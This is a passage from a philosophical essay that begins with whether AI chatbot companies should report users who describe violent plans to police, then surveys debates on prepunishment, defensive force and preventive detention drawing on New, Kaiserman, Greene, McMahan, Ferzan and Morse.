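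Another objection is that people would stop confiding in chatbots. A lonely man who has violent thoughts but no wish to act on them might lose the only place where he can talk about them. Vincent Paquin, a psychiatrist at McGill University, is uneasy about people using chatbots this way at all, because ChatGPT is a commercial product and not an approved health-care device. His warning is fair, but the man may have nobody else to talk to.

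The *Tarasoff* duty offers some evidence about trust, because many American states adopted versions of it. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with and without such laws and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5 per cent. Patients may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. An effect that large is surprising, since therapists' patients presumably commit only a small share of all homicides. Another difference between the states might explain it. Still, the estimate is a reason not to assume that a duty to report saves lives. A would-be killer can also avoid a company's monitoring by running a freely available model on his own computer.

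Companies can also respond without calling the police. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* describes measures announced in October 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end chats with users who seem fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause their accounts. If it pauses a teenager's account for this reason, it plans to tell the parents. Telling a parent might have suited the Texas teenager, whose messages were too alarming to ignore but may not have justified a police visit. But this depends on the company noticing in time, and CNA cites a report by the non-profit Common Sense Media that found ChatGPT's alerts to parents about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders often came late or not at all.

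Legislators have been cautious about requiring reports. Solomon said in April 2026 that "hard cases make bad laws", and the government had not yet decided whether its promised bill on online harms would cover chatbots. Florida's attorney general has focused on how chatbots help criminals. In September, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*, he proposed heavy fines for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. A company could comply with such a law by making its chatbots refuse to help, without reporting anyone.

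A narrow legal duty to report seems justified. It could apply when a company's own reviewers have concluded that a user poses a serious danger to other people, as British Columbia alleges happened in 2025. It should not require a named victim or a date, and it should protect reviewers who make honest mistakes in either direction. The law would also have to require companies to keep reviewing, because otherwise they could avoid the duty by stopping. This duty would not have helped with the second account, which OpenAI did not find in time, and it would still send the police to some people who were only writing stories. Before widening the duty, a government should insist on seeing what the police found when they followed up the 200 referrals.

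## Would it be just to punish someone before the crime?

Police who receive a report from an AI company can visit the user, warn the person in danger, or charge the user with something he has already done, such as stalking, but they can't charge him with a murder he has only described. In 1992 the philosopher Christopher New asked whether it matters so much that punishment comes after the crime, using a far less serious crime as his first example.

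Futility Closet's *Speeding Indeed* (2025) retells a case in which Algy, a driver in Alaska, intends to break the speed limit at 10.31 tomorrow morning on a remote road that has radar but no patrols. He and Ben, a traffic policeman, both know he will do it. Algy radios Ben to say that he will pay the ticket if Ben issues it today, but will leave the country and never pay if Ben waits until after the offence. Ben writes tomorrow's date on the ticket and takes it to Algy's address, where Algy's wife gives him a cheque. Ben cashes it at once, and Algy speeds the next morning.

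*The Ethics of Pre-Punishment (Part Two)* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, sets out New's two conclusions about prepunishment, which means punishing someone for a predicted crime before they commit it. The first is that timing has no moral weight in itself, so prepunishment is as acceptable as ordinary punishment if we know beyond reasonable doubt that the crime will happen. The second is that only our ignorance of the future stops us from prepunishing people, though New admitted that we may never have the necessary knowledge.

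The example makes prepunishment look easier to justify than it is, because Algy consents and pays money, so the fine resembles a fee for permission to speed. Kaiserman's *What's Wrong with Prepunishment?* describes a case without either feature. Ben arrests Algy against his will and jails him for a night, knowing that Algy will speed the next morning and that nobody will be able to punish him afterwards. Kaiserman still concludes that nothing is wrong with this in principle, but probably far fewer people would agree.

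Perhaps people approve of the fine because Algy has already planned to speed. Philosophical Disquisitions reports that New rejected this explanation because the fine is the normal one for speeding and Algy's record will say "speeding". That establishes which offence Ben records, but not why the fine seems fair. Lake (2010), in *Compatibilist Objections to Prepunishment*, considers a case in which Ben knows that Algy will speed, but Algy does not yet intend to and has no idea that he will. Lake thinks New's reasons apply equally well here, in which case New would have to accept fining a man who doesn't understand why he is getting a ticket.

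### The crime that never happens

Ben's ticket doesn't stop Algy from speeding, but in Philip K. Dick's "The Minority Report", first published in January 1956, an agency called Precrime arrests would-be killers in time to save their victims, and then locks them up. Its evidence comes from three "precogs", people who foresee crimes and whose babble the agency records and collates. Wilson and Mescallado (2023) write in *The Minority Report by Philip K. Dick* that the agency's founder, John Anderton, receives a report that he will murder Leopold Kaplan, an army general he does not know.

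The World Dick Made's *The Minority Report* explains that Precrime acts when two precogs agree, and that the third precog's dissent is the minority report. In Anderton's case no two precogs really agree, because each forecast assumes that he knows something different. The first precog foresees that Anderton will murder Kaplan. The second foresees that he will read that forecast and spare Kaplan. The third foresees that he will also learn that Kaplan means to use the failed prediction to destroy Precrime, and will kill him after all. Anderton does shoot Kaplan, but the other people in Precrime's camps have killed nobody.

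Prepunishment comes in two forms, one that leaves the crime to happen and one that prevents it. Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, points out that in the second form the precogs predict what would happen if nobody intervened, which Greene calls "counterfactual murder". They do not strictly see the future, since the murder they describe never takes place. Kaiserman refuses to call the second form punishment, because there is no crime to punish. Greene keeps the word, but either way the two forms need different defences, because Ben will be able to point to a real offence by lunchtime tomorrow, while Precrime will only ever have a forecast.

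A decent government can almost never use the first form for murder. Suppose the police know on Wednesday that Cole will shoot Marsh on Friday. If they can arrest Cole, they can also hold him until Saturday, take his rifle, or move Marsh somewhere safe. To treat Cole as Ben treats Algy, they would have to punish him and then release him in time for the killing. Kaiserman notices this problem and answers that Ben may reasonably let Algy speed, because stopping him for good might require watching him day and night for the rest of his life, which would be out of all proportion. But the police could not reasonably let Cole kill Marsh, so unless prevention is impossible, prepunishing murder means punishing people for murders that never happen.

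### Is he innocent?

The obvious objection is that Algy is innocent when he pays. New replied that "innocent" has more than one meaning. Algy is innocent in the sense that he has not yet committed the crime, but not in the sense that he never will, and whether the first kind of innocence should protect him is the question in dispute. Yaffe (2011) takes the ordinary view, although his theory of attempts would allow punishment this early. He argues that the first question at a trial is whether the defendant committed the crime, and showing that he will commit it does not answer that question.

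New's supporters have to show that people can deserve things for what they will do in the future. The philosopher Fred Feldman gave the example of soldiers who volunteer for a suicide mission and receive medals before they leave, and New used the example of kamikaze pilots. Kaiserman answers the objection that the medal is for volunteering by pointing out that many people would say a soldier who backs out at the last minute never deserved it. He also mentions contract law, where a customer can often sue before the delivery date if the supplier makes it clear that he will not deliver.

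These examples all involve something reversible, which weakens them. An army can take back a medal, and a court can order the return of money, but nobody can give Algy back his night in jail. We may accept early rewards and payments partly because we can undo them if the future turns out differently. To support prepunishment, Kaiserman needs a case in which it seems fair to impose an irreversible harm early.

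Kaiserman offers an example. A is about to punch V, who can protect himself only by pulling B into the way. V knows that B, a mafia enforcer, will punch him tomorrow, although B has not yet received the order. Kaiserman thinks V may use B as a shield. He builds on Victor Tadros's theory of punishment, according to which wrongdoers acquire a duty to bear burdens to protect people from similar wrongs. By tomorrow evening B will have a duty to protect V, so V may use him for protection today. But it is hard to judge the case without being influenced by B's job. Using B as a shield would seem much less fair if he were a gentle man who would lose his temper and punch V tomorrow for the first time in his life.

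Daniel Statman proposed a different reason to think a future criminal is already guilty, based on the problem of moral luck. Factors outside people's control seem to affect how much blame they deserve, and whether someone carries out an intention depends partly on such factors. If luck should not affect what people deserve, perhaps a person deserves punishment for being someone who would commit murder in certain circumstances, whether or not he ever does. Tomlin (2015), in *Should Retributivists Prefer Pre-Punishment?*, doubts that this is prepunishment, because it punishes a present trait and uses the future act only as evidence.

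It also implies, as Tomlin points out, that people who would kill in some situation they will never face deserve punishment too. This is alarming, because a large share of the population might kill in a brutal enough war. Alexander and Ferzan also want to limit how much luck affects what people deserve, but they don't go so far, since they still require that the person chose to fire. Statman himself opposed prepunishment in practice because we know too little about one another.

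### The chance to change one's mind

Saul Smilansky replied to New in 1994 that Algy can still decide, even at the last minute, to drive within the limit. Respecting him as a moral agent means leaving him this "window of moral opportunity". Smilansky did not base the objection on the risk of Ben being wrong.

New answered that if Ben knows Algy will not change his mind, waiting would be "no more than an empty gesture", and that Ben respects Algy's autonomy by acknowledging how Algy will use it. Kaiserman compares this to a case in which Algy owns a time machine that he will never use. In one sense Algy can still go back and prevent yesterday's speeding, but no one would say a court must therefore let him off. The mere ability to avoid a crime does not seem to protect him from punishment if he certainly won't use it.

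This is a good reply on Ben's behalf, because Algy can still choose to slow down when he sets off the next morning. Precrime arrests people before they can make that choice. If officials knew for certain how a woman would vote, they would still have no right to fill in her ballot, because it is her decision. Precrime does something similar when it condemns a man for a decision that it never let him make. It may well be right to stop him, since the victim's life matters more than his chance to decide, but that doesn't justify punishing him. Lake likewise holds that we should prevent a crime if we can, but that this is no reason to punish anyone for it.

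### Can a crime justify a verdict that comes first?

In *Through the Looking-Glass*, the White Queen mentions a messenger who is already in prison, although his trial doesn't start until next Wednesday and "the crime comes last of all". Roy Sorensen's *Future law* (2006) asks whether the Queen treats him unjustly. Sorensen argues that a crime justifies a guilty verdict only by helping to cause it. Since causes come before their effects, a justified verdict can't come before the crime. As Philosophical Disquisitions explains, this argument doesn't directly attack New's claim about timing, though it tends to imply that the claim is false.

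Sorensen's rule would also explain why people hesitate to convict on statistics alone, as with the prisoners in the yard. Kaiserman thinks the rule is much too strong. Suppose a witness testifies that the defendant said the day before the killing that she intended it. The killing did not cause that testimony, but a court may rely on it because, as with Cole's written plan, the same intention caused both the evidence and the act. The same is true of Algy's announcement to Ben.

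But a court that hears this witness also has the victim's body as evidence, and the killing produced that evidence. Kaiserman's example shows that some of the evidence can come from before the crime, but not that all of it can.

A prepunishment might even cause the crime. In another of Kaiserman's examples, Jim imprisons Rosie for a future assault. This makes her so angry that she assaults him when she is released, and he then tells her she has already served her sentence. Stephen Kearns argued in 2008 that such a punishment can't be just, because it causes the crime. Kaiserman agrees that the story is absurd if Jim expects the assault only because he is going to lock her up, but he sees nothing incoherent in it if she would have attacked him anyway. Tomlin concludes that a forecaster, unlike a detective who only has to establish what happened, needs to know what would happen both with and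 without the punishment, and should punish only if the crime happens in both cases.

### Deterrence and remorse

New assumed that punishing people early would deter crime about as well as punishing them late. Preston Greene's *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* (2021) argues that it would not. In his example, a company called MegaTech lets employees collect their own pay from a vault on Fridays. Every Monday, reliable forecasters predict who would steal, and the company fires those people. Anyone who still has a job on Friday knows that stealing is safe, since the only punishment came on Monday. So an employee with no plan to steal can lose her job on Monday because the forecasters correctly predict that she would take the money once she could no longer be punished.

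A switch to prepunishment makes no difference to people who would obey the law anyway, or to people whom no threat deters. It is disastrous for people who obey only because they risk punishment. Without that risk, they become future criminals, and the forecasters catch them. In Dick's story there are few convictions because people know that Precrime would catch them, but Greene would expect the number to rise sharply.

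A government could use both kinds of punishment. Greene compares three combinations:

| Chance of punishment before the crime | Chance afterwards, for those not caught before | Overall chance | Risk at the moment of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

The last two systems punish the same share of offenders, but the one in the second row creates more offenders because someone deciding whether to steal faces only a 10 per cent risk of punishment.

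The threat of prepunishment can still affect what people do before the forecast. A man who would shoot his former wife if he had a gun, and knows it, has a reason never to buy one. But the threat can deter him only if the forecasters wait until he has had the chance to decide against buying the gun. Greene therefore suggests that no one should face prepunishment before taking a substantial step towards the crime, as the Model Penal Code requires for attempts.

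Kaiserman argues that prepunishment would deter slightly more than this. Suppose, for illustration, that of every 100 people who will commit murder, the police could punish 40 afterwards, 30 only beforehand, and 30 never. Without prepunishment, a would-be murderer's chance of punishment is 40 per cent. If the police always prepunish the second group, anyone who reaches the moment of decision can infer that he is among the other 70, so his chance rises to 40 in 70, or 57 per cent. But Kaiserman admits that the police could produce the same effect by sending the 30 a letter instead of punishing them. He appeals instead to earlier incentives, such as a reason for people not to let resentments fester and for parents and teachers to step in. It seems wrong to lock people up for such a speculative benefit when the government could simply help the parents and teachers.

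If the aim of punishment is to make offenders face what they did, prepunishment looks even less useful. In *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism* (2012), Bill Wringe uses such a communicative theory to explain why prepunishment seems wrong. According to Greene, Wringe holds that nobody can feel remorse for something they have not done. Kaiserman imagines an Algy who meets the victims of road accidents during his sentence, becomes convinced that speeding is wrong, and sincerely regrets that he will still speed one day when he is running late. Such regret is believable in a speeding driver but much harder to believe in Cole, because a man who truly regretted that he was going to shoot Marsh could give the police his rifle.

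### Free will and foreknowledge

New's argument requires somebody to know what a free person will do. Some philosophers think there is no fact about a free choice until the person makes it. Kaiserman says that in that case there is no future speeding to punish, so the question doesn't arise. Others accept that there is a fact but deny that anyone can know it, because nothing yet determines Algy's choice. Kaiserman replies that knowledge doesn't require ruling out every possible error. If Algy has sped on that road every day for 20 years and regards speeding as part of who he is, Ben can know that he will do it tomorrow. We know similar things about our friends, such as that one of them will look at her phone today.

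This is convincing for habits, but murder is rarely a habit, and nobody can practise killing Marsh.

Smilansky's *Determinism and prepunishment* (2007) turned the debate into an argument about free will. Compatibilists believe that people can act freely even if determinism is true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature settle everything they do. Libertarians about free will believe that free choices exist and that determinism would rule them out. Smilansky argued that if determinism were true and we could predict everyone perfectly, a compatibilist would have no principled reason to wait before punishing Algy. Algy will speed freely, so he will deserve his punishment, and it is already settled that he won't change his mind. Since most people find prepunishment abhorrent, Smilansky concluded that compatibilism is far more radical than its supporters admit.

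In *Smilansky’s Alleged Refutation of Compatibilism*, Beebee (2008) answered that the trouble comes from perfect prediction, not determinism. Suppose people have the kind of free will libertarians believe in, and the police have a time machine. They visit next week, watch Smith commit a crime, and return to punish him today. His choice is undetermined, but they know what it will be, so waiting to punish him is as pointless as before. The time machine is far-fetched, as is perfect prediction.

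Kearns thought prepunishment poses no special problem for compatibilists because it is "so bizarre that it can be resisted by just about anybody". Smilansky (2008) quotes this line and replies to Kearns in *Prepunishment for compatibilists*. Kearns also argued that even a perfect predictor might not know whether someone would commit the crime regardless of the punishment. Kaiserman considers such knowledge ordinary, since he knows the sun will rise whether or not he eats a banana. But a prison sentence is far more likely to affect whether someone commits a crime than eating a banana is to affect the sunrise.

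Michael Robinson gave the simplest answer in 2010. Compatibilists can say that people deserve punishment only for crimes they have already committed, and accepting determinism does not require them to give this up. The principle also covers time travel. Someone who commits a murder and then escapes into the past still deserves punishment, because the crime is in her own past even though its date is in the future.

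Lake found Smilansky's argument ambiguous. If the reason not to wait for the crime is that Algy *won't* change his mind, libertarians face the same problem whenever somebody knows the future. If the reason is that he *can't*, many compatibilists will disagree, because they think, roughly, that a person can do whatever he would do if he chose to. Lake also offered two objections that do not depend on free will. Algy can hardly find a punishment reasonable while it is still up to him whether the crime occurs, and if he settles his debt to society before the crime, society seems to owe him a crime.

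The second objection is less serious than it sounds. Tomlin observes that the same reasoning could apply to someone who has served a sentence for a murder he didn't commit. Nobody thinks he is now entitled to kill somebody. We would owe him compensation, and presumably owe Algy the same if the police stopped him after he had paid.

Beebee's answer seems to defeat Smilansky's argument. But it does not help anyone who wants to resist prepunishment, because it means both sides must answer New's question.

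### What believers in desert and in good results should say

New aimed his case at retributivists, who hold that wrongdoers deserve punishment and that giving it to them is good in itself. Tomlin doubts that prepunishment is permissible, but he assumed for the sake of argument that it is and asked when retributivists should prefer it. He found that this depends partly on whether punishing a criminal at once is better than doing it ten years later. It also depends on whether a future criminal deserves punishment already, or will deserve it only after the crime and so would receive it in advance.

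| | He deserves it already | He will deserve it only after the crime |
|---|---|---|
| Delay matters | Always punish before the crime | Punish as close to the crime as possible, usually afterwards if unjust punishment is worse than unjust freedom |
| Delay does not matter | No preference | Probably punish afterwards |

The top left answer surprised even Tomlin, because philosophers usually discuss prepunishment as a last resort. He leaves a serious gap by not saying when the future criminal begins to deserve punishment. If having a murder in one's future is enough, then perhaps the government should punish future murderers while they are still children. Kaiserman addresses a version of this worry, that it would be repugnant to punish a baby for its future crimes. He says it would be just as repugnant to punish a very old person who has lost all memory of a crime and can no longer understand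 it, so timing isn't what makes punishing the baby wrong. That seems right, but the comparison suggests that a just punishment needs a close connection between the mind that suffers it and the mind that chose the crime, and before the crime nobody has made the final choice.

Milevski (2014), in *The Utilitarian Justification of Prepunishment*, argues that retributivists cannot defend prepunishment that prevents the crime, because they justify punishment by the offence and here no offence occurs. Utilitarians, who judge a practice by its consequences, don't have this problem, since they would consider a system that stopped every crime ideal. Milevski admits that utilitarianism might require locking someone up for years to prevent a minor offence, and he offers no solution. He also concedes that a practice which prevents the crime is not really punishment. His argument is therefore a defence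 of prevention, and utilitarians still need a reason to add condemnation and hardship to whatever stops the killing. The usual reason is deterrence, which Greene's vault casts doubt on.

People who put justice before general benefit and people who do the reverse are unlikely to persuade each other. Williams says in *Beyond Minority Report* that those who put justice first are powerless to change the other side's mind.

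### Do courts already do this?

Greene (2022) thinks prepunishment already happens, though almost everyone else in this debate assumes it is imaginary. He compares two stories. In the first, precogs report that John is plotting to murder his former wife, Joan, and agents arrest him for "future murder". In the second, John's friends report the plot, and detectives follow him to Joan's house and arrest him for attempted murder as he approaches with a gun. In both stories, the officers arrest John because they believe he would otherwise kill Joan. Greene argues that the different source of evidence makes no moral difference.

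Whether John's sentence is prepunishment depends on what he is being punished for. On the *actual* interpretation, the court punishes him for going to Joan's house with a gun, intending to kill her. On the *counterfactual* interpretation, it punishes him for the murder he would have committed, and his trip with the gun is only evidence that he would have committed it. Some features of American law fit the second interpretation. The Model Penal Code acquits people who fully abandon their plans, and it grades most attempts as seriously as the completed crimes. Some courts ask directly whether the defendant would probably have gone ahead if nobody had interrupted him. Greene claims only that some convictions for attempts probably punish people for the crimes they would have committed.

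Beebee made a similar point about British law on preparing terrorist acts. She thought many people would say such laws are legitimate because they prevent attacks, not because bad intentions deserve punishment. But the purpose of a law can differ from what a court punishes under it. Parliament bans drunk driving to prevent crashes, yet courts punish drivers for driving drunk, not for the crashes they might have had.

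The cases on attempts also count against Greene, at least in England. Cole is guilty once he has aimed the rifle, even if he would have lowered it. The High Court quashed Liam Mason's conviction even though he was about to drive home drunk. So in English law, being about to commit the crime is neither necessary nor sufficient for guilt. Greene could reply that courts need simple rules of evidence, which will sometimes give the wrong answer. But there was hardly any doubt about what Mason would have done. The court still required conduct, which suggests that it treated the conduct as part of the crime.

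Greene's argument is stronger against courts that ask what the defendant would probably have done. People who find Precrime abhorrent should object to a conviction based on the answer, or explain why a prediction by detectives is different.

### When the forecaster can be wrong

Kaiserman rejects each objection in principle, but he says that his arguments clearly support prepunishment only under two conditions. We must know beyond reasonable doubt that the person will commit the crime, which includes knowing that nobody can or will prevent it. We must also know that nobody will be able to punish the person justly afterwards. Kaiserman expects these conditions to be met rarely. For murder they would hardly ever be met, since whoever could punish Cole on Wednesday could almost always save Marsh.

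No real machine would have the knowledge that New's argument needs. New accepted that if we don't know whether someone will change her mind, perhaps we ought to wait and see. Suppose a machine were right about 91 per cent of the people it flagged, as in the estimate for Cole when he takes aim. The other 9 per cent would never have fired, so punishing them for murder would be punishing the innocent even by New's definition. They would also have no way to clear their names, because they could not prove that they would have lowered the gun. Someone wrongly convicted of a murder that did take place can at least hope that somebody else will confess or that a laboratory will retest the blood.

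If the punishment leaves the person free to commit the crime, a mistaken prediction can be discovered when the crime doesn't happen. The state can then refund a fine, with interest and an apology. Issuing speeding tickets in advance might therefore be tolerable even if the predictions were sometimes wrong, though there is no obvious reason to do it.

Anderton's case raises a further problem. Punishment condemns someone for a particular act, so the authorities have to tell him what the act is, which reveals the forecast to him. If Cole learns on Wednesday that he is going to prison for shooting Marsh on Friday, he may be horrified and give up the plan, or he may decide that he has nothing left to lose. A better machine could allow for this by searching for a prediction that stays true after Cole hears it. But if Cole would do the opposite of whatever the machine announces, no such prediction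 exists.

None of this refutes New's first claim, and the date on Algy's ticket may well have no moral weight of its own. But when a court sentences a murderer after the crime, he has already made his choice, and the killing has left evidence that others can check. A government that wants to condemn Cole before Friday should look at what he has already done. He bought a rifle on Tuesday, intending to kill a man with it, and English law can punish him for that without any forecast.

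## May someone be stopped or detained before doing wrong?

If a court jails Cole over the rifle, it punishes him for what he did on Tuesday. Saving Marsh on Friday is a different aim, which doesn't require showing that Cole deserves anything. McMahan (2005) distinguishes desert from liability in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*. If a man deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody's life depends on it. If he is only *liable* to defensive harm, force that stops his threat doesn't wrong him, but there is no reason to hurt him when something gentler would work. Quong likewise gives desert no role in defensive harm.

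### What defensive force requires

Force must be necessary, meaning the defender must use the least harmful method realistically available. The chance of success also matters. *Self-Defense* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2021) gives the example of a victim who can either kill his attacker, with a 90 per cent chance of saving himself, or break the attacker's arm, with a 10 per cent chance. Killing seems necessary there, but much less clearly so if breaking the arm would work 70 per cent of the time. In another example, the victim destroys his own Taser and then has only a gun. Similarly, if a government buys machines that give lethal shocks and closes the service that might have sent someone to talk to Cole, it is partly responsible for having no gentler option.

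Force must also be proportionate. A woman may not use a flamethrower to prevent a slap, even if nothing else will prevent it. The test is stricter for harm to people who are not liable. A defender may kill several members of a gang to save one innocent person from them, but may not kill several bystanders to do so. If Dinelli's gun had hit a customer when the watchbird shocked him, the shock would have been much harder to justify.

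The law has traditionally added a third condition, that the attack be imminent, or just about to happen. This condition is the hardest for early prevention to meet, but whether it matters depends partly on what makes a person liable.

### Three accounts of liability

On McMahan's account, a person is liable if he is morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm through an act that lacks objective justification, even if he is not to blame. Suppose a careful driver's well-maintained car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing up the car. McMahan thinks it fairer for the driver to suffer the harm than for the pedestrian, because he chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk. But if a villain has secretly wired a man's phone to a bomb, the man is not liable when he makes a call, because he could not have foreseen any danger.

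On Quong's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a person is liable if, given his evidence, his act would be permissible only if the victim lacked a right that she in fact has. The careful driver is not liable, because careful driving is permissible even though pedestrians keep all their rights. But a homeowner is liable if she takes aim at a harmless stranger at her door whom she reasonably mistakes for his identical twin, an escaped murderer. Aiming at him could be permissible only if he had lost his right not to be killed.

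Ferzan (2012) argues in *Culpable Aggression* that only culpable people are liable, so neither the driver nor the homeowner is. She says an aggressor can become liable by forming an intention to kill, without justification or excuse, when the defender has to kill him to survive. He can also become liable by knowingly doing something that may make the defender believe this, again without justification or excuse.

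Under all of these accounts, a man who strangles his brother in the delusion that the brother is a demon is not liable, because he is not responsible for what he does. Some philosophers therefore add a permission to give one's own life extra weight, which would let the brother fight back. But only the brother, and perhaps people close to him, have that permission, so a machine that protects strangers would need to be justified on the ground that its force is the lesser evil. This is easy to show for a shock that leaves a bruise but much harder for a lethal one, since killing one innocent man to save another still leaves one innocent man dead.

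### An intention that may not last

Suppose Cole is in his car outside Marsh's house, fully intending to shoot, but would lose his nerve if nobody interfered. McMahan approaches cases like this through examples. In one, a villain in an alley is pulling the trigger at you, but you have secretly emptied his gun. A second villain is about to shoot you from behind a narrow basement window, and you can survive only by shooting the first so that his body blocks the window. McMahan thinks you may shoot him, although you know he is harmless. In McMahan's next version, the first villain checks his gun, finds it empty and never pulls the trigger, which hardly seems to make him less liable to be shot.

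But if wanting to kill is enough in the alley, it is unclear why it would not be enough a month earlier. McMahan asks whether someone who now intends a future killing is liable, and whether it matters that he is preparing for it. Once liability no longer depends on an actual threat, he writes, "I do not know where to draw a principled line." He treats this as a difficulty for accounts based on culpability. But his own account requires a threat, and it is debatable whether a man who will lose his nerve poses one, so Cole's case remains unclear there too.

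Ferzan's first condition covers intentions, but read strictly it also requires that Marsh would otherwise die, which is false if Cole is going to relent. Her second condition then applies only if Cole realises somebody may notice him. So a man who would have lowered his rifle seems to avoid liability if he aims from hiding, but not if he aims in full view. This is odd, because hiding doesn't make him less culpable. Ferzan could avoid this result by judging what is necessary on the evidence the defender has.

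Quong's account works best for this case once Cole raises the rifle, because pointing it at Marsh treats him as if he had no right to his life, whatever Cole would have done next. The account is less useful for Tuesday, when Cole is at a shop counter and the sale does not obviously involve Marsh's rights.

### People who only look dangerous

A prankster who points a replica gun at a stranger and shouts that it is time to die poses no lethal threat. Most people would still say that the stranger would not wrong him by hurting him in self-defence, and some theorists explain this by saying that the prankster has culpably created a situation in which somebody must suffer harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark disagrees and argues that the prankster keeps his right against harm but loses what normally comes with it, such as the right to complain, fight back or claim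 compensation.

The stranger who rings the homeowner's doorbell has done nothing wrong and has no idea that he looks threatening, so he isn't liable under any account. In an earlier discussion of Ferzan's view, McMahan finds the requirement that the threatener actually be culpable appealing. A defender's reasonable but mistaken belief that someone is culpable can excuse what she does to him, but can't justify it.

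| Person | McMahan | Quong | Ferzan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cole on Monday, with a plan but no rifle | Unclear | Probably not liable | Liable only if killing him now is the only way to survive |
| Cole aiming, and about to fire | Liable | Liable | Liable |
| Cole aiming, but about to relent | Probably liable | Liable | Liable if he knows he may be seen |
| Prankster with a replica gun | Liable | Probably liable | Liable |
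| Stranger who looks like a murderer | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Homeowner who takes aim at him | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Careful driver whose car goes out of control | Liable | Not liable | Not liable |

The homeowner is the closest match for a machine that makes mistakes. If McMahan or Quong is right, the harmless stranger may use force against her, and by the same reasoning a film actor with a prop gun may smash a watchbird that dives at him. Unlike the watchbird, the people who sent it out are moral agents, and they know that some of its targets will be harmless. They resemble the careful driver, except that they can expect repeated accidents.

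### Does imminence matter in itself?

*Self-Defense Without Imminence* (2019) argues that the law should not require an attack to be imminent before the victim may use force. If force is the only way to stop an unlawful attack, that requirement forbids the victim's only defence. It would be absurd to make a captive wait if her kidnapper has told her he will kill her in a week and her one chance to overpower him is today, when he brings her food.

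Courts have sometimes required people to wait until danger is imminent before using force in self-defence. Judy Norman's husband had beaten and degraded her for years, and in 1985 she shot him while he slept. In *State v. Norman* (1989), North Carolina's Supreme Court held that the jury did not have to consider self-defence, because the danger was not imminent when she fired. The Model Penal Code is more flexible. Its test is whether force is immediately necessary "on the present occasion", so a captive could use force today to prevent a killing planned for next week.

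Necessity also determines the right answer in the reverse case. If an attack is two seconds away but the victim can stop it by shutting a steel door, killing the attacker is wrong because it is unnecessary, even though the attack is imminent.

But necessity can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that a man who has never thought of murder will kill his neighbour next month, and that the only way to prevent it is to shoot him today. Shooting him is necessary, yet it seems plainly wrong. Ferzan argued in an earlier article, *Defending Imminence* (2004), that the imminence requirement ensures that defence responds to aggression rather than to a mere prediction of it. This man has committed no aggression, so he has done nothing to make himself liable. But the kidnapper has already done a great deal to make himself liable, even though his planned killing is a week away,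 so a person can become liable long before an attack is imminent.

So imminence probably matters only as a sign that force is necessary and that the person has become liable. It may still be a good legal rule, because frightened people overestimate threats and overlook ways out. It also limits private force to emergencies in which the police can't arrive in time, but that reason hardly applies to a machine the police operate. The risk of misjudging a threat applies strongly, because on the earlier estimates nobody could be reasonably sure of Cole until he took aim. Before then, the case for force is weak, though there may be a good case for less drastic measures.

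### Neither desert nor disease

A less drastic measure is to lock Cole up until he is no longer dangerous. In *Protecting Liberty and Autonomy*, Morse (2011) calls the American law on such detention "desert/disease jurisprudence". The state may confine people who deserve it because of a crime, or people whose mental disorder makes them dangerous. On Monday, Cole is sane and has committed no offence, so he fits neither category. Morse had earlier named this gap in the title of *Neither Desert nor Disease* (1999).

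Morse would leave the gap open. He argues that retributivists cannot stretch desert to cover danger, and that detaining sane sex offenders after their sentences is "blatantly punishment by other means". He considers detention purely for the public good coherent in theory but unacceptable in practice, and accepts that the public will be less safe without it. Other scholars doubt that the gap is as wide as it looks. Klein and Wittes (2011) call it an "article of faith" that preventive detention runs counter to American law. In *Preventive Confinement of Dangerous Offenders* (2004), Morse also concluded that such detention is more common than people usually assume, and predicted that it would continue.

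Ferzan (2011), in *Beyond Crime and Commitment*, wants to fill the gap openly because she thinks legislatures have been filling it badly, by creating offences of early preparation that carry more punishment than anyone deserves for so little conduct. She proposes "liability to preventive interference", modelled on self-defence. A responsible person who begins a course of criminal conduct gives the state a right to stop him, even if he doesn't yet deserve much punishment. Her work with Larry Alexander also separates stopping a person from blaming him. Cole would presumably become liable on Tuesday, when he buys the rifle.

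The comparison with self-defence gets weaker the longer detention lasts. An attacker who drops his gun is no longer liable to force, and everyone can see that he has dropped it. If Cole gives up his plan in a cell, he cannot show anyone that he has. If the state detains him because of an intention, it needs a way to release him once he no longer has it, and his promise is weak evidence that he doesn't. Ferzan's proposal is much easier to defend for a few days' detention, with the rifle confiscated and Marsh warned, than for indefinite detention.

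According to *Prevention and the Limits of the Criminal Law*, the philosopher Douglas Husak would go further and let the criminal law detain people for traits that predict danger, as long as those traits are under their control. A person might be detained for owning a rifle, for example, but not for being 19. This condition protects people from being detained for things they can't change, but it could still allow harmless people to be detained, since many of them own rifles.

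### Who may be presumed harmless?

In *Dangerousness and Criminal Justice* (1981), Jean Floud and Warren Young argued that everyone has a right to be presumed harmless, much as defendants have a right to be presumed innocent. They held that people who have already caused or attempted serious harm can lose this right. The question then is how to share the remaining risk fairly between the offender, who may be harmless now, and his possible victims.

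Walen (2011), in *A Punitive Precondition for Preventive Detention*, develops a similar idea. A person normally has the status of someone the state must expect to obey the law. A just punishment for a crime can take away that status as well as liberty, and the state may then detain him for longer because he is dangerous. Walen says the loss should be proportionate to the crime, so presumably a shoplifter would keep his status. His theory gives no ground for detaining Cole, who has no convictions. In his 2026 book *Punishment, Penalty, and Incapacitation*, described in Rutgers Law's *New Book*, Walen allows restrictions on four grounds: deserved punishment, forfeited rights, an enforceable duty to restrict oneself, and a lack of accountability. The third ground might cover someone with a dangerous infection who refuses to stay at home.

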